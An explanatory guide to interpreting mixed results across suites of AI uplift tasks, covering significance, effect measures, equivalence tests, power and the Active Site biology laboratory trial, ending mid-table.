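# How to interpret mixed uplift results across a suite of AI capability benchmarks

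## What an uplift study measures and what a mixed result is

A human uplift study measures how much access to an AI model changes what people can do. Researchers give some participants a model, leave the others without one, and set both groups the same task. The uplift is the difference in performance between the two groups. Most of these studies concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many concern biology, where people worry that a model might help an untrained person do dangerous work that used to require an expert.

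Uplift results matter outside research. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, that developers have tied their own risk thresholds to evaluations, and that uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about whether to release a model.

A study often covers several tasks because no single task represents a whole field of skill. The tasks a study reports together form a suite. A result is mixed when some tasks in the suite show a statistically significant gain and others do not.

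### Two arms and a lottery

An uplift study usually has two groups, called arms. Participants in the treatment arm can use the model, while those in the control arm cannot but can usually search the internet, so the study measures how much the model helps beyond internet search. For example, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) split 153 novices this way for eight weeks of laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

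Researchers assign participants to the arms at random. If participants chose for themselves, the more motivated or technical ones might pick the model, and their advantage would look like uplift. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured. In a well-run trial, any difference in results between the arms therefore comes from access to the model or from chance, and the statistics below account for chance.

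Researchers measure performance either as a score or as success or failure. In the second case, they compare success rates, the share of each arm that completes the task. They normally count all participants in the arm they were randomly assigned to, even those in the treatment arm who ignore the chatbot. The result is therefore the effect of having access to the model, which can be smaller than the effect of using it well.

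Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies. All but one of the studies were randomised trials with at least two arms, and sample sizes ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

An uplift study compares how well people perform tasks with and without a model. The more common way to evaluate AI is to test the model alone, by giving it a fixed set of benchmark questions and scoring its answers. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but it doesn't measure how well people perform with the model's help. A user can ask the wrong question, distrust a correct answer, or understand the answer and still fail at the lab work. In the eight-benchmark study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, models working alone often beat the novices who had models to help them. An uplift study can use benchmark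 questions as its tasks, as this one did, as long as people answer them with and without a model.

The word "uplift" presupposes an improvement, but some studies find none, so Paskov and colleagues call it a misnomer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or zero. "Uplift" is still the established word, and it covers negative effects too.

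### Standard error, confidence interval and p-value

Suppose 20 people attempt a task with a model and 20 without. In the treatment arm, 14 succeed (70%), compared with 8 in the control arm (40%). The estimated gain is 30 percentage points.

Another 40 people would probably have given a different figure. The standard error measures how far such estimates typically stray from the true gain because of who happened to be in each arm. For two success rates it is

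SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ]

where p₁ and p₀ are the success rates in treatment and control, and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of people. Here that is √(0.7 × 0.3/20 + 0.4 × 0.6/20) = √0.0225 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. The n is the number of people whom the researchers randomised. Ten attempts by one person do not count as ten people, and an analyst who treats them so will get a standard error that is too small.

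The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 0.6 to 59.4 points. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain the "95%" as a property of the method, meaning that over many valid studies, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true gain. It is not the probability that this one interval does. They add that, if the assumptions behind the calculation hold, true gains inside the interval are more compatible with the data than those outside it.

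The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed, if the true gain were zero and every other assumption held. An estimated gain of 30 with a standard error of 15 is 30/15 = 2 standard errors from zero, so its two-sided p-value is 0.046. "Two-sided" means that the probability counts estimates in both directions. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less.

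A p-value is calculated by assuming that the model makes no difference, so it cannot be the probability that the model makes no difference, though people often read it that way. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found this mistake, among others, in students, clinicians, researchers and teachers of statistics. People made fewer errors of some kinds when results were presented as estimates with intervals, but error rates stayed high.

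The cut-off is a convention, and whether a result near it counts as significant depends on the choice of method. Fisher's exact test, which analysts often prefer for small groups, gives a two-sided p of 0.11 for the same 14 and 8 successes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the threshold for new claims about the effects of AI at 0.005, a tenth of the usual 0.05.

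### Three ways to state one gain

The same two success rates yield three common measures of effect, all of which appear in uplift research.

- The risk difference is the treatment rate minus the control rate: 70% − 40% = 30 percentage points. ("Risk" is a medical habit and here just means the probability of success.)
- The risk ratio is the treatment rate divided by the control rate: 70/40 = 1.75.
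- The odds ratio compares odds, that is, successes per failure. The odds are 14 to 6 in treatment and 8 to 12 in control, so the ratio is 2.33/0.67 = 3.5.

A risk difference of 0 means no effect, as does a value of 1 for either ratio, according to *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of the standard handbook for reviews of medical trials.

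If 70% of people succeed with the model and 40% succeed without it, the odds ratio is 3.5, but people with the model are 1.75 times as likely to succeed (the risk ratio). The two ratios are nearly equal when success is rare and diverge when it is common. *Measuring dichotomous outcomes using risk ratios, odds ratios, and the risk difference* (Richardson, Dwan and Kanellopoulou, 2023) compares rates of 7.5% and 5%, where both ratios are about 1.5, with rates of 75% and 50%, where the risk ratio is still 1.5 but the odds ratio is 3.

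The choice of measure can also change which task seems to have the largest uplift:

| Control rate | Treatment rate | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 15 points | 4.0 | 4.75 |
| 40% | 70% | 30 points | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 95% | 15 points | 1.19 | 4.75 |

The middle task has the largest uplift by risk difference and the smallest by odds ratio, while the hardest task has by far the largest by risk ratio. *Rank reversal in indirect comparisons* (Norton, Miller and colleagues, 2012) showed that the three measures can also rank medical treatments very differently. Readers comparing published uplift figures should therefore first check which measure each one uses. The comparison table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 trial with 15 red-team cells as "no significant uplift",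 with a p-value of 0.64. For a trial of two Anthropic models, it lists ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, supported only by descriptive statistics. The first entry is the result of a significance test and the second gives effect sizes, so the entries alone don't show whether uplift differed between the trials.

### The example suite

The example suite is an invented data set of eight tasks, A to H, that illustrates the problem. For each task, the researchers recruit a new group of 40 people and assign 20 to each arm. The whole suite therefore takes 320 people, and chance variation in one task's result is independent of the others. In real suites, the same people often do several tasks, so one person's good or bad day can affect several results. Gains are risk differences, each with a standard error of 15 percentage points.

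| Task | Estimated gain (points) | 95% confidence interval | Two-sided p-value | Significant at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10.6 to 69.4 | 0.008 | yes |
| B | 35 | 5.6 to 64.4 | 0.02 | yes |
| C | 30 | 0.6 to 59.4 | 0.046 | yes |
| D | 25 | −4.4 to 54.4 | 0.10 | no |
| E | 20 | −9.4 to 49.4 | 0.18 | no |
| F | 10 | −19.4 to 39.4 | 0.50 | no |
| G | 5 | −24.4 to 34.4 | 0.74 | no |
| H | −5 | −34.4 to 24.4 | 0.74 | no |

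Task C is the worked example above. Using the same standard error for every task is a simplification. With 20 people per arm, 15 points is about right when success rates are mid-range, but too large when almost everyone fails or succeeds.

Three of the eight tasks show a significant gain. People can read that in at least three ways.

A model can be good at one kind of work and poor at another, so the literal reading of the table, that the model helps on A, B and C but not on the other five, may be true. But the table is weak evidence for a dividing line between C and D, because with 20 people per arm, each person accounts for 5 percentage points. If one more person in the control group had completed task C, its gain would have been 25 points, its p-value would have been about 0.10, and the headline would have been uplift on two of eight tasks.

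It is also possible that the model helps on all eight tasks and that the estimates differ mostly because the groups are small. Any gain between 10.6 and 24.4 points lies inside all eight intervals, so a model that added 20 points to every task could easily have produced this table. But the intervals are so wide that they are also consistent with large differences between tasks.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain three significant results that all favour the model, along with positive estimates on seven of the eight tasks. If the model made no difference on any task, about one task in twenty would still come out significant, and half of those would favour the control arm. The researchers also fixed the suite in advance. The results would be much less remarkable if they had run forty tasks and published only these eight.

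Intermediate interpretations, in which the model helps on most tasks by different amounts, may well be the most plausible. Counting significant results does not distinguish between any of the interpretations.

### Four questions about one table

Which reading matters depends on what the reader wants to know, and people who argue over a mixed result are often asking different things.

Some people want to know whether there is any uplift across the suite as a whole. Several weak results in the same direction can help answer this, even if none is significant alone. Others want to know which tasks the model helps with, perhaps to decide where to put safeguards. This is harder to answer from the same data, because the answer for each task rests mainly on 40 people. A third question is how much the model helps, for which estimates and intervals are more useful than p-values. Task A's interval includes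 gains from 11 to 69 points, even though its p-value is only 0.008.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues against making a yes-or-no answer about uplift the goal of a study. It argues that uplift is not well defined until someone states a risk model (who the actor is, what they want, and what resources they have), and that a good study should take several well-defined measurements over the course of the work instead of testing whether uplift occurred "as a single binary inference". The yes-or-no question still seems a reasonable place to start for a reader who only has to decide whether to look further.

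The table alone does not show whether the uplift matters for risk. The reader also needs a smallest uplift of concern, a gain fixed in advance below which the judgement of risk would not change. Suppose it is 15 points on every task. All eight intervals contain 15, so the true gain could be below 15 points on task A, even though the gain there is significantly different from zero, and above 15 points on task H, even though the people with the model did slightly worse there.

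## Why "not significant" does not mean "no uplift"

The data from the example suite give fair support to the claim that the model helped with tasks A, B and C, but almost none to the claim that it did not help with the other five. Someone summarising the suite would probably make both claims.

Take task A, with a gain of 40 points (p = 0.008), and task F, with a gain of 10 (p = 0.50). Written out in full, the inference is:

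1. Task A shows a significant gain.
2. Task F does not show a significant gain.
3. If a task shows no significant gain, the model does not help with it.
4. So the model helps with task A and not with task F.

A model can help with a task even when the measured gain is not significant. With 20 people per arm, a true gain of 20 points would fail to reach significance about three times in four.

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to the medical habit of calling non-significant trials "negative". One trial they criticise compared two treatments for internal bleeding in 100 patients, although a sample-size calculation had called for 1,800. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials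 of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five showed a significant benefit, but together the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors took a long time to appreciate the treatment because so many of the results were non-significant.

Researchers often mistake a non-significant difference for evidence of no difference. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* reports a count by Greene and colleagues, who examined 88 medical reports that investigated or concluded equivalence between treatments. In 59 of them, the claim of equivalence was based on a non-significant test for a difference.

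### Comparing two tasks directly

A more careful reader might say only that the model helps more with task A than with task F. That is a claim about the difference between two gains, so the analyst has to test the difference. Here it is 40 − 10 = 30 points. Different people did the two tasks, which makes the errors independent, and the standard error of the difference is

√(15² + 15²) ≈ 21 points.

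The difference is therefore 1.4 standard errors from zero, with a two-sided p-value of 0.16. The two gains do not differ significantly from each other, even though one is highly significant and the other is far from significant. Tasks C and D have gains of 30 and 25 points, only one of which is significant at the 0.05 level, and the p-value for the difference between them is 0.81.

The classic statement of this point is *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006), which argues that, apart from the arbitrariness of the 0.05 threshold, even a large change in p-value can reflect a change in the underlying effect that is well within chance. *Banishing "Black/White Thinking"* (Born, 2019) turns their numbers into a classroom exercise about two invented drugs, one with an effect of 25 (p = 0.012) and the other with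 an effect of 10 (p = 0.32), both with a standard error of 10. Most of Born's students vote that the first drug is significantly better, but the p-value for the difference is 0.29. The blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) calculates that if two runs of an identical experiment gave p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, their results would be only 1.1 standard errors apart.

A non-significant difference in uplift between two tasks also does not show that the model helps equally with both. The 95% interval for the difference between A and F runs from −12 to 72 points, so the suite provides very little evidence about which task benefits more.

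How the reader picks the pair also matters. Tasks A and H have the widest gap of the 28 possible pairs, at 45 points, and a direct test gives p = 0.03. But eight estimates with standard errors of 15 points would span about 43 points on average even if the true gain were the same on every task.

When the same people do both tasks, the calculation changes. People who succeed at one task tend to succeed at the other, so part of the error is shared and cancels in the comparison:

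SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where r is the correlation between the two estimates. With r = 0.5, the standard error for A and F would fall from 21 to 15 points, and the 30-point difference would just reach significance (p = 0.046). An analyst who has the data for each participant can do all this in one regression, where the comparison appears as the interaction between task and model access.

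Researchers often don't test whether two effects differ. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* reviewed studies of whether a treatment affected males and females differently, and found that only 29% of the analyses tested the interaction between sex and treatment. Most of the others compared which sex had a p-value below 0.05. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* describes a well-known experiment in which the hormone oxytocin had a significant effect in a game that involved trust (one-tailed p = 0.04) but no significant effect in a game that involved only risk (p = 0.98). The researchers concluded that oxytocin specifically affects trust, without testing whether the two effects differed.

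In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the only significant result for a single task depends on which participants are counted. Among the 128 with near-complete attendance, 80% of those with models completed a cell culture task, against 63% of those without (risk ratio 1.28, one-sided p = 0.025), and no other task showed a significant difference. Among all 153 participants, the risk ratio for the cell culture task was almost the same, at 1.25, but the p-value was 0.059. These results are weak grounds for reporting that chatbots help with cell culture and nothing else. Hong and colleagues also warn against reading much into single tasks, because participants chose what to attempt and some tasks opened only after others were finished.

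### Reading a null result by its interval

The confidence interval is a better guide to a non-significant result than the p-value. The 95% interval for task H runs from −34.4 to 24.4 points, so it includes a gain of 20 points, even though task H looks like the clearest null in the suite because people with the model did 5 points worse than people without it. Testing the estimate against a true gain of 20 points instead of zero gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10, so the result is not significant evidence against a 20-point uplift either.

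Born recommends another way to read a null result, the counternull, which Rosenthal and Rubin introduced in 1994. The counternull is the value as far from the estimate as zero is, but on the other side, and the data support both values equally well. The estimate on task D is 25 points, so its counternull is 50. The task D result is therefore as consistent with the model adding 50 points as it is with the model not helping.

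### The smallest uplift of concern

Calling a gain too small to matter requires deciding how large a gain would matter. Medicine has long had a threshold for this, the minimal clinically important difference. *Making 'null effects' informative* puts it at about 9 mm on a 100 mm scale for lower back pain, because that is where patients say they feel slightly better instead of the same. The equivalent in an uplift study is the smallest uplift of concern. It has to come from an argument about harm rather than from statistics, based on considerations such as how many people might attempt the task and how bad each additional success would be.

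Researchers should decide how large a gain would be worrying before they see the results. Otherwise, someone who has seen that task H's interval ends at 24.4 can announce that only gains of 25 points or more are worrying. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* likewise recommends that researchers running drug trials specify and justify the margin in advance.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggests that psychologists with no theoretical or practical basis for choosing a threshold use the smallest effect that their available sample can reliably detect or rule out. This is a poor rule for assessing risk, because smaller studies would treat larger uplifts as negligible. If half the participants succeed, the threshold would be about 21 percentage points with 100 people per arm, and about 46 with 20 per arm, as in the example suite.

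Whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio also matters, especially when success is rare. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of 77 people with models and 5 of 76 without completed a core sequence of three tasks, the main outcome. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval for the risk difference, computed from the same counts, runs from roughly −10 to 7 percentage points. The trial therefore rules out an uplift of 15 percentage points but not a doubling of the success rate, so its implications depend on which of these is the smallest uplift of concern. Calling the result null is accurate in both cases, but doesn't tell readers that a doubling remains possible.

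### Testing whether a gain is too small to matter

An equivalence test starts by assuming that the gain is large enough to matter, whereas an ordinary significance test assumes that it is zero. Lakens explains the usual version, which consists of two one-sided tests. With a margin of 15 points, the analyst tests whether they can reject a gain of 15 or more, and then whether they can reject a loss of 15 or more. If they can reject both, the true effect is close enough to zero to ignore in practice.

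A risk assessor usually cares only about the upper margin, since a model that made people worse at a dangerous task would not be a worry. A test against that margin alone is called a non-inferiority test. The name comes from drug trials, where researchers use it to check whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. In an uplift study, they would check whether people without the model do worse than people with it by more than the margin. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes it as a one-sided equivalence test that needs fewer participants for the same power.

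For task H the steps are as follows.

1. Fix the margin in advance, here 15 points.
2. Assume that the true gain is at least 15 points.
3. Measure how far the estimate falls below the margin, in standard errors: (−5 − 15)/15 = −1.33.
4. Find the one-sided p-value, which is 0.09. To rule out the margin at the 5% level, the analyst needs a value of −1.645 or lower in step 3.

The Task H result therefore does not rule out a 15-point gain. The 90% interval gives the same answer, because its upper end, 19.7 points, is above the 15-point margin. (The interval is 90% because a one-sided test at 5% leaves 5% in each tail.) The 90% interval is a slightly easier standard than the 95% interval and would just rule out a 20-point gain, so researchers should fix both the error rate and the margin in advance.

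| Task | Estimated gain | Counternull | Upper end of 90% interval | One-sided p against a gain of 15 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 25 | 50 | 49.7 | 0.75 |
| E | 20 | 40 | 44.7 | 0.63 |
| F | 10 | 20 | 34.7 | 0.37 |
| G | 5 | 10 | 29.7 | 0.25 |
| H | −5 | −10 | 19.7 | 0.09 |

None of the five null results (tasks D to H) rules out a 15-point gain. Lakens calls a result undetermined when it is neither significantly different from zero nor equivalent to it, and all five results fit that description. With a standard error of 15, people with the model would have to do about 10 points worse than the control arm before the test could rule out a gain of 15.

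The remedy is more people. The number needed in each arm is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / M²

where M is the margin, 1.645 corresponds to the 5% error rate, and 0.842 to 80% power (an 80% chance of ruling out the margin if the true gain is zero). If half the participants succeed in both arms and the margin is 0.15, this comes to 6.18 × 0.5/0.0225, or about 137 people per arm. Testing both sides would take 191, the figure in Lakens's table for a margin of 0.3 standard deviations, which is what 15 points amounts to at a 50% success rate.

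The required sample size rises quickly if the model helps a little. A true gain of 5 points is only 10 points below the margin, so the test needs about 310 people per arm.

### Can any study show that a model is safe?

A study can clear a model under this standard even though no data can exclude every possible gain, because researchers need to rule out only gains of a stated size or larger. Regulators approve generic drugs on evidence of this kind. *Through the looking glass*, a guide to non-inferiority trials, notes that only an infinite sample could show exact equivalence.

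A study of one task with 137 people per arm would have 274 participants, about two and a half times the median in the studies that Paskov and colleagues covered. Running all eight tasks of the example suite at that size with separate groups would take about 2,200 people. Having the same people do several tasks would reduce that number, as would combining evidence across tasks if the question is about the average gain. Lakens expects that in most cases only a combined analysis of many studies can rule out very small effects.

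The objection is stronger when the harm is so severe that even a tiny gain matters. Under the same assumptions, ruling out a gain of 1 percentage point would take about 31,000 people per arm, and no one is likely to run that study. A developer therefore can't call the model safe based on a non-significant uplift result, and needs other grounds, such as safeguards or evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

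Failing to rule out a gain is not evidence of danger either. The right response to an inconclusive result depends on who bears the burden of proof, and statistics can't settle that. Altman and Bland think it is usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it, but they question whether absence of evidence justifies inaction when public health is at stake. Replacing a test against zero with a non-inferiority test moves the burden from those who suspect uplift to those who deny it.

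A badly run study can pass a non-inferiority test. If participants ignore the chatbot, or the task is so hard that everyone fails, the two arms will look alike whatever the model can do. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* calls this a lack of assay sensitivity, meaning the study could not have detected a real difference. One safeguard is to include a task the model is already known to help with and check that the study detects the gain.

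### What a Bayes factor adds

A p-value from an ordinary test can count against the hypothesis of no uplift but never in its favour. A Bayes factor can do either. It is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. To compare a gain of zero with a gain of 20 points, for an estimate x with a standard error of 15, the formula is

Bayes factor = exp{[(x − 20)² − x²] / (2 × 15²)}.

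Task H's result is 3.8 times as likely if the model adds nothing as it is if the model adds 20 points. Task F's result is equally likely under both hypotheses, because its estimate of 10 points lies halfway between them. Neither result is significant, but task H gives modest evidence against a 20-point uplift, while task F gives no evidence either way.

The Bayes factor depends heavily on the alternative. For the same result on task H, the Bayes factor in favour of zero is 1.2 against a gain of 5 points and 85 against a gain of 40. Anyone who wants to report strong evidence of no uplift can get it by choosing an implausibly large uplift as the alternative. Analysts usually spread the alternative over a range of gains, but then the width of the range affects the result similarly. The smallest uplift of concern is a natural starting point, and researchers should fix the alternative in advance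 for the same reasons. Born adds that people can impose cut-offs on Bayes factors as easily as on p-values.

To get the probability of no uplift from a Bayes factor, the reader multiplies it by the odds they gave the hypotheses beforehand, then converts the resulting odds to a probability. On task H, a reader who thought zero and 20 points equally likely, and considered no other possibility, would end up with a 79% probability of no uplift. That falls to 49% for a reader who started with odds of four to one in favour of a 20-point gain, perhaps because the model does the task well on its own.

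## Statistical power when few people are tested

Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a significant result when the true gain is a given size. Power depends on that size, so the same study may be almost certain to detect a gain of 60 points and very unlikely to detect a gain of 10. With 20 people per arm, each test in the example suite has so little power to detect a moderate gain that the suite's results would probably look mixed even if the model helped equally with all eight tasks.

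### Calculating power for two success rates

If researchers could repeat a study many times, the estimated gains would form a bell-shaped (normal) distribution centred on the true gain D, with a spread of one standard error. An estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. Power is therefore the share of the distribution above that threshold:

power = Φ(D/SE − 1.96)

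where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. (The formula leaves out significant results in the wrong direction, which are rare unless the true gain is very small.)

For a task in the example suite with a true gain of 20 points, the steps are as follows.

1. Find the smallest significant estimate: 1.96 × 15 = 29.4 points.
2. Measure how far that is above the true gain, in standard errors: (29.4 − 20)/15 = 0.63.
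3. Look up the share of a normal distribution more than 0.63 standard errors above its centre, which is about 27%.

A one-sided test, which can detect only a gain, lowers the threshold to 24.7 points and raises the power to 38%. It would also make task D significant, so researchers need to choose the test before they see the results.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of people needed in each arm. For 80% power, the true gain has to be 1.96 + 0.842, or about 2.8, standard errors from zero, which leads to

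n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / D².

If the model raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, the required sample is 7.85 × 0.48/0.04, or about 95 people per arm. The whole suite would then need 1,520 people instead of 320. Because D is squared, detecting half the gain takes about four times as many people.

### How often equal gains look mixed

Suppose the true gain is 20 points on every task. With 27% power per test, about two of the eight tasks will be significant on average (8 × 0.27). The chance that none is significant is 8% (0.73⁸), and the chance that all eight are significant is about 1 in 40,000. About 92% of such studies would therefore show a mixed result, even though the true gain is the same on every task. Three or more significant results, as in the example suite, would occur in 36% of all such studies.

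Even with larger groups, results will often look mixed when a model helps on every task. With 95 people per arm and 80% power on each task, an average of 6.4 of the eight tasks would show a significant gain, but all eight would do so in only 17% of studies. To have an 80% chance of eight significant results, researchers would need about 181 people per arm, or nearly 2,900 across all eight tasks. If the standard for concluding that a model helps across the board is a significant gain on every task, even a good study of a uniformly helpful model will usually fail to meet it.

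These figures assume that different people do each task. If the same people do every task, a treatment arm that happens to contain several talented people will do well throughout, so mixed results become somewhat less common.

### Why significant estimates are too large

On every task in the example suite, an estimate has to exceed 29 points to be significant. If the true gain is 20 points, every significant estimate therefore overstates it.

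Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, measure this overstatement with the exaggeration ratio, which is the average absolute value of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. At 80% power the ratio is only 1.12, but it becomes a problem below about 50% power. The table applies their definition to the example suite. The sample sizes assume success rates centred on 50%.

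| True gain (points) | Power with 20 people per arm | Average significant estimate (points) | Exaggeration ratio | People per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 36 | 7.1 | 1,566 |
| 10 | 10% | 36 | 3.6 | 389 |
| 20 | 27% | 39 | 1.9 | 95 |
| 30 | 52% | 42 | 1.4 | 40 |
| 40 | 76% | 46 | 1.2 | 21 |

The average significant estimate is nearly the same whether the true gain is 5 points or 30, so the significant results on tasks A, B and C (40, 35 and 30 points) are little guide on their own to the size of the gains. Summarizing them as "where the model helps, it helps by 35 points" would probably overstate the gains. Including the non-significant estimates in the summary avoids this bias.

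Gelman and Carlin also calculate how often a significant estimate has the wrong sign. In the example suite, this would happen for only about 4% of significant estimates if the true gain were 10 points, so it is rarely a concern there. It can matter when the true effect is tiny compared with the standard error. Their example is a study of 2,972 people in which the share of daughters was 8 percentage points higher among the most attractive parents than among other parents (p = 0.015). Previous research on sex ratios suggested that any real difference would be well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from a study of that size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would be about eight times the true size on average.

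Statisticians disagree about how useful these calculations are. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, argues that the idea of a sign error is incoherent. He would rather teach people about inflated estimates using the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that could be significant. Gelman replied beneath the post that the calculations are worth doing regularly because people often select results by their significance. Readers of a mixed suite can more easily start with the critical effect size, since finding it requires only the standard error and no guess about the true gain. Estimating how inflated a result is requires such a guess, and Gelman and Carlin insist that it come from outside the study.

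### Many answers from few people

Benchmark studies can seem to have more data than they do, because each person can answer many questions. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, for example, novices worked on biology benchmarks for up to 13 hours. One person's answers are not independent, since someone who is good at biology, or at using chatbots, will tend to do well on most of the questions.

The design effect measures how much this matters. If each person answers m questions, and the correlation between two answers from the same person is ρ (the Greek letter rho), then

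design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would carry the same information. Suppose 20 people in each of two arms answer 50 questions each, and answers from the same person have a correlation of ρ = 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 2,000 answers carry as much information as about 185 independent ones.

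An analyst who treated all 2,000 as independent would calculate a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The correct standard error is 7.3 points, larger by a factor of the square root of 10.8. A gain of 10 points has a p-value below 0.0001 with the smaller standard error and 0.17 with the correct one.

Adding questions soon helps very little. Doubling them to 100 per person would raise the effective number of answers from 185 to 192, and no number of questions could raise it above 200 (the 40 people divided by ρ). Doubling the number of people instead would raise the effective number of answers to 370. A simple way to avoid the mistake is to give each person one overall score and compare the scores between arms.

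The same problem arises when one group of people does several tasks. When planning their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.40 between success at two of the tasks. Their later statistical models also predicted the results much better when they accounted for differences in participants' skill.

### The Active Site trial

The trial by Hong and colleagues, the largest published test of whether chatbots help novices with laboratory biology, shows how low power affects results across a real suite. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, describes it plainly in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

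The participants, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The 76 people in the control arm could use the internet, with chatbots blocked. The 77 in the treatment arm could use the internet and also the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters. Before randomisation, everyone had four hours of training in using such models. Participants worked alone, without instructions, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which arm the samples came from.

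Three of the five tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and production of a harmless virus) made up the core sequence, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all three. The last column of the table shows the power for each result if the model had doubled the odds of success, calculated with the formula above but for the researchers' one-sided test.

| Task | Control | Treatment | Gain (points) | 95% interval | One-sided p | Power if the odds doubled |
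|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | −9.9 to 6.9 | 0.759 | 34% |
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 4.2 | −8.6 to 16.9 | 0.329 | 48% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 | −1.8 to 28.1 | 0.059 | 66% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | −2.8 | −14.9 to 9.2 | 0.752 | 58% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 6.3 | −5.2 to 17.8 | 0.192 | 47% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 3.8 | −5.6 to 13.4 | 0.290 | 34% |

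The treatment arm did better on four of the five tasks, but no difference was significant, even without correcting for multiple tests. Cell culture came closest. About half of the participants could do it, so it was also the task most likely to show a significant result if the model had doubled the odds of success on every task. This may partly explain why cell culture stands out, but it cannot explain why participants with models did slightly worse at cloning, where the models often gave wrong answers.

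The cell culture result was significant only among the 128 people with near-complete attendance. That analysis excluded 12 people from the control arm and 13 from the treatment arm. Only two of the excluded people in each arm had succeeded at the task, so leaving them out raised both success rates. The result for the 128 is weaker evidence than the result for all 153, because access to a model could affect who stays to the end, and the people who remain in the two arms may then not be comparable.

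The core sequence had the least informative result. Active Site points out that when only about 6% of people succeed, one or two lucky participants can swing the comparison. If two more people in the treatment arm had completed the sequence, that arm would have been ahead. With five successes in the control arm, the treatment arm would have needed at least 13 for a significant result, more than two and a half times the control arm's rate.

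Finer measures gave more information. In cell culture, people with models succeeded about six days earlier (p = 0.02). Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the treatment arm than in the control arm. This is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 independent coin tosses, because the same people are counted at every step and no one can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones. A regression that allowed for the order of the steps put the probability that models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. A Bayesian analysis that pooled the five tasks suggested a modest but uncertain gain.

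### What the trial was designed to find

Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power. From pilot simulations, they expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the treatment arm to complete the core sequence, and calculated that they would need about 75 people per arm for a one-sided test, or about 89 for a two-sided test. For the control arm, which worked without a model, their estimate for cell culture was close (53% expected, 55% actual), but their estimates were too high for cloning (58.5% expected, 18% actual) and virus production (42% expected, 12% actual).

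How much power the trial lost because of this depends on how a model helps. The trial was planned around a gain of 21.6 percentage points, which is equivalent to a risk ratio of 2.15 or an odds ratio of 2.9 if the control rate is 18.8%. At the actual control rate of 6.6%, these are three different effects, and the formula gives the trial about 98% power to detect the 21.6-point gain, 65% for the odds ratio of 2.9, and 46% for the risk ratio of 2.15. So the trial could reliably detect a model that helped one in five novices succeed where they would otherwise have failed, but could not reliably detect one that doubled a small chance of success.

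Other people's expectations were also too high. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the main outcome before the results were known. The table compares their median forecasts with the planning assumption and shows the power the trial would have had if each prediction had been exactly right.

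| Prediction | Control | Treatment | Power of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 90% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 37% |
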